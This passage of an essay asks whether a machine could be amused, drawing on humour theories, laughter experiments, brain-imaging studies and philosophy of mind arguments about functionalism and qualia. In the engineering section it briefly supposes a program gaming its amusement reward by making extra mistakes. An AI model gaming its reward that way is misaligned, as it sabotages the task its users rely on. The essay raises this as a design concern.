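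According to Minsky, laughter helps in two ways. The shaking and wheezing distract the person too much to continue the absurd reasoning, while the absurdity stays in short-term memory, where a censor can learn from it. One of his examples, from Freud, is a man who orders a cake, exchanges it for a glass of liqueur and leaves without paying. He says he gave the cake for the liqueur, and he owes nothing for the cake because he didn't eat it. Each step resembles sound reasoning, and Minsky thought each listener has to work out what went wrong and how to avoid it in future.

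On this account, old jokes stop being funny because the listener has already built the censor. Minsky noticed that jokes about sex stay funny longer than nonsense jokes, and suggested that the censors for sex learn slowly. That is possible, but his only evidence for it was the jokes it was meant to explain.

Minsky returned to the subject in *The Society of Mind* (1986), in a section called *Humor and Censorship*. He wrote that humour may be essential to learning what not to think, although people who wonder whether a computer could have a sense of humour tend to see it as a pleasant luxury. He suspected that scolding marks a state of mind as undesirable, while derisive laughter also makes the mind record the states that came before it, which ties up temporary memory and so disrupts whatever the person was doing.

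For Hurley and colleagues, amusement is a reward for looking for mistakes, while for Minsky it helps a person not to repeat them. It could do both. Minsky said less about why amusement is pleasant, and complained that nobody had a sophisticated theory of pleasure. In a note, he conjectured that pleasure began with a brain centre that one activity could switch on to quiet competing ones. This idea is useful to an engineer because it describes pleasure by what it does.

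### The counterexamples

Greengross and Mankoff accept that the theory in *Inside Jokes* explains jokes with a set-up and a punchline very well. They argue that it fails elsewhere, because people can correct a covert false belief without being amused, and can also find things funny when they have no such belief to correct.

For the first claim they give three examples. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, but nobody laughs on learning that they are equal. A crossword solver may take the clue "Pop Star" to mean a singer and then see that the answer is "Nova", which is satisfying but not funny. In the last example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people quickly say that the ball costs ten cents, and they aren't amused to learn that it costs five.

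Hurley and colleagues explained how they would judge such cases when they answered other critics on HuffPost, though they did not discuss these particular ones. They accepted that one solid counterexample is enough to make a theory's defenders amend or discard it, and said they had already had to extend their own theory. They also warned that an apparent counterexample may depend on a misunderstanding of the theory's terms.

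This defence works for the bat and ball, since a person who has just answered "ten cents" holds that belief overtly. It also works for the illusion if someone has asked the viewer which line is longer. It is weaker for the crossword, because experienced solvers expect clues to mislead them and may never commit to the singer, though a beginner might.

One of the authors' own examples is harder to explain away. To show, against the benign violation theory, that a harmless misunderstanding needn't be funny, they imagined one person saying "I've got a cold" and another, who thinks the first person feels cold, offering a blanket. The second person made an assumption without noticing, acted on it and then learned that it was false, and no harm was done. The example seems to meet all five conditions, yet the authors present it as unfunny.

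Greengross and Mankoff give three examples of amusement without a false belief: someone saying "nice weather" in the rain, a cartoon of a pocket knife with nothing but corkscrews, whose title explains that it is French, and an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* that the viewer has seen many times. The theory explains the *Seinfeld* example well, because viewers who know the plot can still enjoy the characters' mistakes. Guaspari notes that jokes about other people's errors should be the ones that stay funny when repeated. This doesn't explain why anyone laughs again at a familiar pun.

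The theory's proponents could reply that the cartoon's readers had covertly assumed that a pocket knife has a variety of tools, and that the person who says "nice weather" is pretending to be someone foolish enough to believe it. Both replies are plausible. But if every expectation counts as a covert belief and every ironic speaker counts as pretending to be a fool, the theory becomes as hard to refute as the incongruity theory. Greengross and Mankoff therefore ask for rules that independent judges could apply and agree on.

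Two stories from the book show why such rules are needed. A woman means to stop at a cash machine on her way to a shop, but forgets. In one version, a friend asks her where the nearest machine is, and this reminds her. In the other, she looks for the machine's receipt to check her balance and realises that she never went. The book treats only the second version as funny, because the search committed her to a false belief. The distinction is reasonable, since nobody looks for a receipt without assuming that there is one. But Greengross and Mankoff doubt that the second version is funny, and the theory offers no way to settle the disagreement.

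Greengross and Mankoff also question how amusement could have evolved from laughing at oneself. The authors' basic case is someone who finds their sunglasses on their own head, but the two critics point out that people in this position are often hardly amused. They add that amusement mostly accompanies the correction of trivial mistakes, and that people don't find serious ones funny at all. The authors could answer that people don't know how serious a mistake is until they find it, so even a small pleasure might keep them checking, but this answer would need evidence that such a small reward was enough. Mapping Ignorance raises a related doubt, that the mistakes in jokes are usually about one particular situation, so leaving them uncorrected would hardly damage a person's general knowledge.

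### What an engineer would build

The doubts about the evolutionary explanation matter less to an engineer, who can build in a reward without showing that it once helped anybody survive. The two theories would require quite different machines.

| | Suslov | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the program stores | The likeliest readings of recent words | A picture of the whole situation, with the assumptions behind it |
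| What triggers amusement | It must replace a reading that it has already passed on | It finds that an unexamined assumption was false, and that this is harmless |
| What happens next | It deletes the old reading, and may print a laugh | It receives a reward, which makes it more likely to check again |

Suslov's program would be much easier to write, because he specified its steps and captioning software already does something similar. Hurley and colleagues offer no algorithm, and Guaspari reports that they call their picture of the mind's workings an "impressionistic sketch". An engineer would also have to decide what "covert" means in a computer, where a programmer can list every stored assumption. A covert assumption might be one that the program reasons from but doesn't normally examine.

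A program rewarded with amusement for catching its own mistakes could earn more of the reward by making more mistakes. People do something similar when they pay a comedian to mislead them, but few engineers would want a captioning system to make extra mistakes for the reward.

Even so, the second machine has the better claim to an emotion. It evaluates what has happened, because it must judge whether the mistake is harmless, and the outcome affects what it does later. In Suslov's machine, the deletion affects nothing afterwards. Goldenberg and Gross would also want the state to reorganise the machine's processing for a while, and a reward that only adjusts future behaviour might not do that. Minsky's account could supply this reorganisation. If catching a mistake also stopped the current line of reasoning, quieted competing activities and kept the machine's attention on the absurdity while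 it learned from it, the machine would have a good claim to functional amusement.

In *Laughing with machines*, Hietalahti (2021) thinks a machine with a humanlike sense of humour would also have to be able to laugh at itself, and therefore to question its own algorithms and databases. The machine that Hurley and colleagues describe could correct its belief about the goldfish without ever doubting the way it forms beliefs. Minsky's censors would bring it closer to meeting Hietalahti's requirement, because it would also learn which of its habits of reasoning to distrust. Neither the censors nor the ability to question itself would show whether the reward felt pleasant to the machine, a problem that Dennett raised about pain in the 1970s.

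## Whether noticing an incongruity and being amused come apart in people

If people are amused whenever they notice an incongruity, an engineer who wants an amused machine only needs to build one that detects incongruities well. Suslov thought amusement also required a deletion, and Hurley and colleagues thought it required a reward, but both argued mainly from jokes they had picked themselves. Psychologists and neurologists have gathered more direct evidence by surprising people with things that aren't jokes, scanning people's brains while they listened to jokes, and making patients laugh with an electric current.

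### Laughing at a weight

Incongruity is hard to test with jokes, because they also contain sex, insults and characters, and because people who have agreed to rate jokes expect to find them funny. In 1970 the Swedish psychologist Göran Nerhardt used weights instead. In the usual version of his task, participants believe they are in a study of perception. They lift a series of identical-looking weights, each about 500 grams, and compare each with a standard one. Then they lift another that looks the same but weighs either 50 grams or 3 kilograms.

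People often smile or chuckle when they lift the last weight, and some laugh aloud. Nerhardt found that they did so more when that weight differed more from the earlier ones. He concluded that incongruity can amuse people without any resolution, since nothing in the task explains why one weight is so different.

Lambert Deckers and his colleagues at Ball State University in Indiana repeated the experiment many times. The people who laughed more also tended to rate the experience as funnier, so they were probably not laughing just from embarrassment. In an experiment with 90 students, the odd weight was funnier when it came after a larger number of ordinary ones, which fits the idea that an expectation has to build up first. Attention also mattered, since people reacted more to an odd height if they had been judging height and to an odd weight if they had been judging weight. According to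 Gizmodo, Deckers and Debra Hricik also got smiles and laughs with everyday objects, such as an apple that they had hollowed out and sometimes filled with something heavy.

But the amount of laughter doesn't closely follow the size of the incongruity. Beyond a certain point, a larger difference in weight didn't make people laugh more, and weights that were too heavy amused them more than weights that were too light. *A weight discrimination task testing the effects of various degrees of incongruity* (2011) points out that in some of Deckers's early data, changes of equal proportion were not equally funny. A program that calculated its amusement from the size of its prediction error would therefore differ from people even on this simple task.

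Nerhardt first tried the task at a railway station, where he pretended to be running a consumer survey and asked passengers to judge the weight of suitcases. They didn't laugh at the odd ones. They almost certainly noticed when a suitcase was far too heavy, so they seem to have registered the incongruity without being amused. Nerhardt got laughter only after he moved to a laboratory and put student volunteers at ease.

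The passengers may have reacted this way because they were in a hurry and took the survey seriously, but a serious situation doesn't always prevent amusement. In a 1985 study by the psychologist Thomas Kuhlman, students rated jokes as funnier in the middle of an exam than in an ordinary class, perhaps because they were glad of the interruption.

The psychologists Robert Wyer and James Collins suggested instead that participants who lift the odd weight begin to suspect a trick, and then see the experiment as less serious than they had thought. If so, the incongruity does have a resolution, and Suslov could say that "this is a prank" has replaced "this is a study of perception". This would also explain the reaction of the passengers, who may have gone on believing the survey was real. It fits the effect of the discrepancy's size too, since a wildly wrong weight makes people more likely to suspect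 a trick. The experiments therefore show that an incongruity can amuse people without a joke, but not whether it can do so without a second reading.

Thomas Shultz held that older children need to resolve an incongruity, and he tested this by altering jokes. In one, a mother tells the doctor that her baby has swallowed a fountain pen. The doctor says he will come at once and asks what she is doing in the meantime, and she answers, "Using a pencil." Shultz removed the incongruity by having her answer that they don't know what to do. To remove the resolution, he kept her original answer but had the baby swallow a rubber band.

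Shultz and a colleague gave such jokes to schoolchildren in 1974. From about the age of eight, the children found the original jokes funniest, those without a resolution less funny, and those without an incongruity least funny. The six-year-olds liked the first two kinds equally. Critics objected that the rubber band may remove some of the incongruity along with the resolution, because the pencil no longer clashes with anything in particular. But the children still found an unresolved clash funnier than no clash. Incongruity therefore contributes to amusement, though the passengers at the station show that it doesn't guarantee amusement.

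### Getting a joke and enjoying it

Neuroscientists have used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to look for the difference between getting a joke and enjoying it. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which indicate indirectly, and a few seconds late, which brain regions have been more active.

In *The functional anatomy of humor*, Goel and Dolan (2001) played 60 jokes to 14 people in a scanner. Half the jokes depended on meaning, such as "What do engineers use for birth control? Their personalities." The other half were puns, such as the one about a golfer who wore two pairs of trousers and got a hole in one. The participants also heard every set-up with a plain ending, in which the engineers used the pill and the golfer was cold. They pressed a key to show whether each item amused them, and on average 62 per cent of the jokes did.

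The jokes produced more activity than the plain endings in regions that process language. Jokes about meaning involved the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain, while puns involved regions on the left, including some that handle the sounds of speech. Goel and Dolan then compared the jokes each person found funny with those the person did not. For both types, the difference appeared in the medial ventral prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead that helps process rewards. Activity there also rose with how funny people later rated the joke.

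One set of brain regions seems to be involved in getting a joke and another in enjoying it. But the second comparison assumes that people understood the jokes they didn't find funny, and the researchers didn't check this. Some of the difference could come from jokes that people didn't understand.

People took about 2.8 seconds to respond to a joke and 2.6 to a plain ending, but they were no slower for jokes they rated as funnier. If they spent the extra time replacing one reading with another, they did so just as much for jokes that hardly amused them, which would count against Suslov's claim that the replacement is the amusement. This is weak evidence, because the response time also includes deciding which key to press.

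In *Neural correlates of humor detection and appreciation*, Moran, Wig and colleagues (2004) used more natural material, scanning people's brains while they watched full episodes of *Seinfeld* or *The Simpsons*. Getting the jokes involved frontal and temporal regions on the left side of the brain, while enjoying them involved the amygdala and insula on both sides, which neuroscientists often connect with emotion.

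A Stanford team led by Dean Mobbs reported in 2003 that funny cartoons activated the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that is important for reward. Reason's *A Good Snort* (2003) relays a news account of the study of 16 people. The region responded within seconds to a funny cartoon but not to a feeble one.

According to the same account, cocaine, money and pretty faces activate these circuits too, so the activity isn't specific to amusement. In *When laughter arrests speech*, Westermann, Lotze and colleagues (2022) tickled people in a scanner until they laughed and also found activity in the nucleus accumbens, although there was no joke. At most, then, Mobbs's result suggests that a good cartoon is rewarding. Other studies of humour have found no significant activity in this reward system.

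The most careful attempt to separate the two processes had mixed results. Prenger, Gilchrist and colleagues (2023), in *Establishing the Roles of the Dorsal and Ventral Striatum in Humor Comprehension*, studied 26 young adults. The researchers expected getting a joke to activate the upper part of the striatum, which helps with working memory and ambiguity, and enjoying it to activate the lower part, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The participants heard 40 jokes and 40 ordinary sentences, said which were which, and rated how funny they were. They then watched an episode of *Seinfeld*. The researchers treated the two seconds before each burst of recorded laughter as getting the joke and two seconds in the middle of the laughter as enjoying it.

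The lower striatum was active in both cases, while the upper part was reliably active only when people got the joke. This is a partial separation, and the method may have obscured it, because the researchers identified the regions for getting a joke by comparing jokes with ordinary sentences. The jokes were also much funnier, so the comparison would pick up any enjoyment too.

Their evidence that the upper part plays no role in enjoyment is also weak. They calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They got 1.22 for the jokes and 0.86 for *Seinfeld*, both close to 1, the value that favours neither hypothesis.

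*Humor and emotion*, a 2021 meta-analysis from the University of Georgia (not Morreall's paper with the same main title), combined 57 fMRI studies with a total of 1,248 participants. It found that complex humour activates brain areas strongly associated with emotion, which makes it hard to see humour as purely intellectual. But the studies compared humorous material with matched controls, so the combined result can't separate the brain activity of getting a joke from that of enjoying it.

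The main limitation of fMRI is that it shows only which regions are active when people are amused, whereas studies of brain damage can show which regions amusement needs. Watson (2006) cites a 1999 study by Shammi and Stuss in which patients with damage near the front of the frontal lobes could still tell humorous cartoons and jokes from ones that weren't humorous, but their emotional response was disturbed. Goel and Dolan add that most of the badly affected patients in such a study had damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, close to where brain activity rose with funniness in their own participants.

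These patients are the best evidence that recognising humour is not enough for amusement. They could recognise jokes, as a joke detector does, but something was missing from their response. Frontal damage can dull other emotions too, so the patients may have lost some general capacity for pleasure rather than something specific to humour. Even then, detecting jokes would not be enough to make a computer amused.

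Healthy people may also need to do more than resolve an incongruity to be amused. *Verification of the Four-Stage Model of Humor Processing* describes a theory on which amusement comes only when people elaborate on what they have understood. After understanding the joke about the fountain pen, for instance, a listener might picture a mother whose main worry is what to write with.

### Laughter and amusement without a joke

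In 1998 the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried and colleagues described a 16-year-old girl whose brain they had stimulated while preparing her for epilepsy surgery. When they stimulated a small area of the left superior frontal gyrus, a ridge along the top of the frontal lobe, a weak current made her smile and a stronger one made her laugh. She also felt merry. When the doctors asked what was funny, she named whatever was in front of her, such as a picture of a horse or the doctors standing around. *Laugh-induced seizure*, a case report of another patient, notes that stimulating the same area consistently produces laughter.

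The current started the laughter and the merriment without any joke. It is less clear that the girl was amused, because amusement is about something. Perhaps the current only made her laugh and feel cheerful, and she then invented a reason, as people sometimes do when they can't explain their own behaviour. Or perhaps it made the horse seem funny to her. In that case she was amused, though her amusement was misplaced, like fear of a tiny, friendly dog. We can't tell which happened from one patient's remarks.

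If she was amused, Suslov's theory has trouble explaining why, because she had no reading to delete. He could say that the current set off the discharge into the muscles that normally follows a deletion. But then the amusement would come with the discharge, and the deletion would be only its usual cause. Hurley and colleagues would have less trouble, since a current might trigger the reward that normally follows catching a mistake, much as a drug can produce pleasure without the events that normally cause it.

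Doctors have seen similar effects deeper in the brain. *Affect before diagnosis* describes people with Parkinson's disease who received stimulation through electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. Some laughed and said they felt mirth, while others cried but did not feel sad. Stimulating the same structure can therefore produce an emotional display with or without the feeling.

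Disease can also separate laughter from mirth. Neurologists call laughter pathological when it is out of proportion to the person's emotional situation, and in many recorded cases the patient felt no mirth. Pathological laughter occurs in pseudobulbar palsy, in which brain damage weakens a person's control over the muscles of the face and throat, and in the gelastic seizures that Bican Demir and colleagues reviewed. *Laugh-induced seizure* suggests that the frontal lobe handles the movements of laughing and the temporal lobe the emotion. This would explain why patients can have one without the other, but it does not fully account for Fried's patient, who felt merry when the current reached her frontal lobe.

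Provine's observations of healthy people show that laughter without amusement is common. He and his students recorded 1,200 bouts of laughter in public places and noted what people had said just before them. They judged only about 10 to 20 per cent of the remarks to be even remotely humorous. A typical remark was "I'll see you guys later." The true figure may be somewhat higher, since some remarks are funny only to people who know the situation. But it would have to be several times higher for laughter to be a good sign of amusement, so a machine trained to laugh whenever people laugh would mostly be learning a social behaviour.

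### Familiar jokes and guessable punchlines

Suslov predicted that a joke stops being funny once a person knows it, because they no longer fall for the false reading. The psychologist Harry Hollingworth had tested a similar idea by 1911, in *Judgments of the Comic*. Ten women at Barnard College in New York sorted 39 jokes into ten piles, from funniest to least funny, once a week for five weeks.

The women rated the jokes slightly less funny as the weeks went on. With the funniest pile counted as 1, the average rating went from about 5.5 in the first week to 6.2 in the last. The real decline may have been larger, because the women had to use all ten piles every time, however bored they were. By the last week they were rather bored, so Hollingworth told them it was the final session, and the jokes whose ratings had been getting worse recovered a little.

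The type of joke made a large difference. Puns, witty remarks and sharp retorts sank in the ranking, while naive remarks and mishaps that people had brought on themselves rose. Hollingworth's explanation was that a pun has to deceive the listener, who can't be deceived the same way again, whereas a person watching somebody else's blunder was never deceived.

This supports Suslov on puns, the jokes his model fits best, but not on humour in general. It also supports Guaspari's suggestion, made about the theory in *Inside Jokes*, that jokes about other people's errors stay funny longest. But a ranking can't show whether the women still found the puns a little funny in the fifth week, and Suslov's explanation implies that they wouldn't have. Prenger and colleagues explain why some jokes stay funny by proposing that people usually get a joke only once but can enjoy it again whenever they elaborate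 on it.

In 1974 the psychologists Howard Pollio and Rodney Mers played recordings of the comedians Bill Cosby and Phyllis Diller, stopped them just before each punchline, and asked listeners to write down what was coming. A different group heard the complete recordings. The second group laughed more at the jokes whose punchlines the first group had guessed more accurately, and rated them funnier, even though guessing a punchline should spoil a joke much as remembering it does.

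This result is the opposite of what we would expect if amusement depended on surprise. It doesn't show that guessing a joke makes it funnier, since different people did the guessing and the laughing. Clear, well-made jokes may be both easier to guess and funnier. But a machine that was amused in proportion to its surprise would have ranked these jokes in roughly the wrong order.

In experiments published in 2014, the German psychologist Sascha Topolinski showed people important words from the punchlines of jokes before they read the jokes. People found a joke funnier if they had seen the words some minutes earlier, but less funny if they had seen them immediately before it. Topolinski's explanation was that seeing the words earlier makes the punchline easier to process, and that people enjoy this ease as long as the words don't give the joke away.

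Suslov's model can explain the spoiling, since a fresh hint would lead the listener to choose the correct reading from the start. It might even explain the improvement. The listener's brain has to keep the second reading in memory until the punchline, and a faint earlier hint could help keep it there without making it the preferred reading. But Suslov didn't predict this, and Topolinski's explanation has the advantage of also accounting for the source of the pleasure.

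Suslov's claims about timing are harder to assess. When Shultz asked students in what order they had noticed the parts of a joke, they said they had noticed the hidden meaning only after the punchline puzzled them. This suggests that they searched for the second reading then, rather than already having it in memory. But Suslov thought the brain stores rival readings unconsciously, in which case the students couldn't have reported a reading they already had. Goel and Dolan started every punchline four seconds after the beginning of the set-up, so their results can't show the effect of an earlier or later punchline. A fair test would keep the wording of a pun the same and vary only the delay before the decisive word, to see whether the pun fails when the delay is very short or very long, as Suslov predicted.

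## Whether running the mechanism would be feeling the emotion

Suppose a psychologist ran such a test and the results fitted Suslov's model exactly. An engineer could program the mechanism into a computer, feed it the joke about Uncle William's chest, and watch it delete "box" when it reached the word "leg", but nobody would yet know whether the computer was amused.

A functionalist, who defines a mental state by its causes and effects, can argue that the right machine would be amused:

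1. Amusement is whatever state plays a certain role. Roughly, harmless incongruities cause it, and it causes pleasure, laughter and an urge to tell somebody.
2. An engineer can specify that role as a computation.
3. Anything that performs the computation is in the state.
4. So a computer that performed the computation would be amused.

The fourth claim follows from the first three, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Which one they reject matters, because people use "a machine can't really feel" to express several different objections. The word "pleasure" in the first claim doesn't settle the question, because a functionalist defines pleasure by its role too, perhaps as a state that makes a creature seek more of whatever caused it.

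### Emotions that nobody programmed

An engineer might give a robot emotions without trying to. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) traced emotions to the way motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. When an event fulfils or violates one motive, it can disturb the processes that other motives have started. Imagining the event can have the same effect.

A household robot might be carrying hot soup to the table when it hears glass break near a child. It has no time to weigh all its goals, so it needs a quick way for the new goal of protecting the child to interrupt the old one. Until it has confirmed that the child is safe, its processing may keep returning to the child, even if this makes it spill the soup. The robot is then in a state that does much of what worry does in a parent, even though no programmer wrote a worry routine.

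Sloman (1990) later agreed, in an online discussion, that emotions may emerge from the behaviour a system needs to survive in the real world, and said that he and Croucher had argued much the same. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, linked the main features of human motives to design constraints and described a setting for designing an agent with some of those features.

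This supports the second premise. If emotions result from having several goals and too little time, they depend on conditions that an engineer can describe and a robot can share. In Suslov's model, too, the humorous effect is a by-product of a deadline, but his program has no goals for a joke to disturb. Worry also fits Sloman and Croucher's account better than amusement does, because a joke seldom fulfils or frustrates any of the listener's goals. The account could perhaps cover amusement if the robot had a standing goal of keeping its beliefs accurate, as the theory of Hurley and colleagues suggests.

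None of this shows that the robot with the soup would feel worried. The argument that comes closest to showing this is about brains.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the pleasantness of amusement, *qualia*. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued that any two systems with the same detailed functional organisation have the same qualia. A system's functional organisation consists of its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on outside input, regardless of what the components are made of. The description has to be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, which for a brain probably means describing single neurons.

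In a thought experiment adapted from Chalmers, surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that take in and send out the same signals, until her whole brain is silicon. Chalmers sets his version at a basketball game, while this one takes place at a comedy club. Because each chip does the work of the neuron it replaced, the woman laughs throughout where she would have laughed without the surgery, and says that she is enjoying the show.

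If the final, silicon version felt nothing, her amusement would have to either vanish all at once or fade. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would end it, and the surgeons could switch it on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump. If it faded, then halfway through the operation she would be only faintly amused while sincerely reporting that she had never heard anything so funny. She would be reasoning properly but mistaken about almost everything she felt. Chalmers finds it more plausible that her experience never fades, and so that the silicon version is amused as well.

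The American philosopher John Searle imagined a more disturbing outcome, in which the patient notices that her experience is shrinking and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice say that all is well. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could form this horrified new belief, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle would hardly say that the chips had the belief.

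People can be wrong about their experience, and some blind patients insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that such patients are not reasoning normally, whereas the woman in the comedy club is. A better objection comes from a sceptic who thinks the silicon version feels nothing. This sceptic already believes that its reports of amusement are worthless, although they come from the same organisation as the woman's, and so seems to have no reason to trust her reports when she is half silicon. Chalmers says that she is at least conscious and rational, and that conscious, rational beings generally judge their experiences correctly, but all our evidence for that generalisation comes from people whose brains were made entirely of neurons.

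His second argument addresses the possibility that silicon has different feelings. Suppose that neurons produce amusement and the matching chips produce mild irritation. Somewhere in the series there must be two stages that differ in at most a tenth of the brain but feel noticeably different. The surgeons could install the silicon version of that part as a backup, with a switch. If they flipped the switch back and forth during a joke, the woman's amusement would turn into something else and back again, but she would go on chuckling and notice nothing. This is harder to believe than the fading, since the change would be large and sudden and she could be giving it her full attention.

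The argument supports the third premise, but only for a machine that copies a brain in great detail. A program that runs Suslov's model shares almost none of the woman's organisation, so we can't draw conclusions about it from her case. The argument also doesn't show that such a copy could exist. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that Chalmers's principle would still hold if only neural systems were ever conscious, because the laws of nature might prevent other materials from having the right organisation. If no computer could calculate what a neuron does, the functionalist's second premise might be false, but Chalmers says his principle would still hold. He sees little evidence that computers are limited in this way.

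### Jefferson's demand

Geoffrey Jefferson, whose 1949 lecture Turing answered, would have rejected the first premise. He denied that machines could feel pleasure or grief, and said that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. For him, a feeling had to cause the behaviour, and a state that merely played the same role would be an imitation.

Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that other people think either. His reply shows that Jefferson was asking for too much proof, but not that the first premise is true. A person also has more evidence that a neighbour thinks than that a computer does, because the neighbour has the same kind of brain and grew up in much the same way.

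Turing also proposed a practical test, in which an examiner questions the machine about its sonnet. The examiner might ask whether "a spring's day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine might answer that it wouldn't scan. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call the machine an easy contrivance if it could keep giving answers like this. An examiner could also ask a computer why a joke is funny. But current language models can hold such a conversation, and many people who are impressed by the answers still share Jefferson's doubt. The test seems to measure understanding better than feeling.

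Some of the doubt comes from the word "machine". *Can machines think*, an article in the journal *Philosophy*, quotes Jefferson's remark that when people say wireless valves think, "we may despair of language". It explains that we usually think of a machine as something without a private life, which does not daydream while it works. If this is part of what the word means, then no machine is amused, but only by definition, just as no bachelor is married. If a computer turned out to have a private life, we would need another word for it.

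Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, reports an argument about pleasure from the philosopher Kurt Baier. Baier argued that some experiences are pleasant in themselves, but that a robot's state would not be, because an engineer could always reprogram the robot so that the state that had made it act pleased made it act hurt. Putnam doubted that any experience is pleasant in itself. He also doubted that the reprogramming would always be possible. It might be easy if the state were at the edge of the system, but not if it were a highly structured state of the whole brain.

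Hurley and colleagues' theory would require a machine that is rewarded for catching mistakes in its beliefs. If that reward is a single number, a programmer can put a minus sign in front of it, and the machine will start to avoid checking its beliefs. Baier would ask what made the number pleasure rather than pain before the change. A functionalist should probably answer that a single number was neither. To count as pleasure, the state would have to affect much of what the machine attends to, remembers and tries to repeat, and a minus sign could not reverse all of that.

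### A nation that laughs

The philosopher Ned Block supplied an example that supports Jefferson's objection. He imagined everybody in China using two-way radios to do the work of neurons, each person sending signals to others according to simple rules, with the whole network connected to an artificial body. If the rules were right, the population would have the functional organisation of a brain. Sprevak (2006), in *Can robots have human feelings?*, uses the example to argue that a computer probably couldn't have human feelings, since a computer can be built out of anything, including people with radios.

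Sprevak puts the population at 1.3 billion, and a brain has about 100 billion neurons, so each person would have to do the work of about 77. Suppose they manage it, and somebody tells the artificial body the joke about the two goldfish in a tank. Signals go round the country and the body laughs. Most of the participants don't know that anyone has told a joke. It seems absurd to say that something other than the participants was amused, even though the network contained a state with the right causes and effects. If nothing was amused, the first premise is false.

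Chalmers replies that it should seem just as absurd for 100 billion neurons to be amused, yet they are. He also applies his replacement argument, in which surgeons could replace the woman's neurons with tiny people instead of chips, or connect her to people of normal size by radio. The same awkward questions would arise about the halfway stage. He then lets the people take over one another's tasks until a single clerk does everything with written records. He accepts that the system of clerk and records would have the experiences, though the clerk would not.

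Some readers will think the clerk example refutes the argument, rather than accept it as a surprising result. The example is hard to believe, but it may also mislead us, because the clerk would need an enormous amount of time to process one joke and we have no experience of recognising amusement in anything so slow. Our reaction to Block's nation is some evidence against the first premise, but I would not rest a theory of mind on it.

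If Chalmers is right, the machine could be amused even if the functionalist's first premise, that an experience *is* its role, is false. He thinks that a system with the right organisation and no experience is at least conceivable, and that this may be enough to refute the premise. But he also thinks that in the actual world the organisation always brings the experience with it, as a matter of natural law.

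### Only living things have feelings

In *The Feelings of Robots* (1959), the philosopher Paul Ziff attacked the third premise. He argued that only living creatures can literally have feelings, and that a robot is a mechanism, not an organism, so it can break down but can't die. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, notes that Ziff's argument doesn't depend on any particular technology, so progress in robotics alone does not answer it.

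The philosopher J. J. C. Smart replied within months in *Professor Ziff on robots*. He questioned whether being alive rules out being a manufactured mechanism. If Genesis were literally true, Adam and Eve would be artefacts, but nobody would conclude that they had no feelings. Putnam later argued similarly that if we discovered that superintelligent creators had built us and foreseen everything we would say, this would not show that we had never been conscious.

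Putnam also recounts a version of the argument that Ziff gave him in conversation. If a plant in the garden looks and grows like a flower but contains gears and miniature furnaces, we call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. So structure, rather than behaviour, determines whether something is alive. Putnam answers that plants don't behave much, so we have little but structure to go by. With something that acts like a person, the organisation of its behaviour should count for more. He imagines two androids with the same psychology, one built from soft, protoplasm-like material and the other from hardware. On Ziff's view, we might have to call the first conscious and the second not, just because of what they contain.

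He also discusses the objection that when a robot makes us laugh, we are really appreciating the programmer's wit, just as we appreciate the musicians when we play a record. This is true of Siri, whose jokes come from scriptwriters, but not of a robot that starts out as helpless as a baby, learns from the people around it and eventually invents a joke of its own. Its programmer invented a system that could produce jokes but may never have thought of this one. The robot therefore gets the credit for the joke, though making a joke isn't the same as being amused by it.

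Putnam concluded that whether such robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat them as members of our linguistic community, and until we do, the statement that they are conscious is neither true nor false. He was inclined to include them, because excluding them for having hard parts seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour. This conclusion is humane but hard to believe about feelings. Someone with toothache is in pain whatever other people decide, and the same would presumably be true of a robot that could be in pain.

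Ziff relied heavily on how English speakers use words like "alive", and usage can change. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) defends his conclusion with a better argument, that a creature's biological nature affects what its behaviour means. That argument depends on what a living body contributes to emotion, which is mainly a biological question.

### Storms, sums and stones

Searle attacked the third premise too. In 1980 he remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. By the same reasoning, the fact that a computer simulates amusement is no reason to think it is amused.

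Dennett (1978), in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, had already made the same observation about hurricanes. He wrote that expecting to get wet from a simulated one would be like cowering before the word "lion". He imagined a program that, given the input that an anvil has fallen on someone's foot, prints a description of the person hopping about with a tear in his eye. A programmer could add the person's nerve activity, memories and even "shimmering hot flashes" of anguish to the description, but there would be no pain in the computer.

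But a programmer can also use the program to run a robot, so that the computer makes the robot tremble instead of printing that somebody trembles. Dennett, who included the essay in *Brainstorms* (1981), pointed out that the difference between describing and doing isn't always clear. His example is a Terry Winograd program that moved blocks around in a simulated world. When it "puts a cube on the table", it is hard to say whether it moves a cube or only describes moving one.

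Some simulations are also instances of what they simulate. A calculator that simulates addition does add, and a computer that simulates a chess player's moves plays chess. Dennett compares intelligence to breathing, since artificial respiration is real respiration. Other things must have a particular origin or be made of a particular material to count as real. A chemist's perfect copy of Château Latour isn't Château Latour, because the real wine has to come from a particular place.

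The storm and calculator examples therefore can't refute or prove the third premise unless we already know whether amusement is more like rain or more like arithmetic. In Suslov's model, it is more like arithmetic. A computer that simulates deleting a reading really deletes one, and he says the deletion is the humorous effect. Laughter is more like rain, because it involves muscles and breath. But if a feeling is an essential part of amusement, we can't tell which amusement resembles until we know what feelings are.

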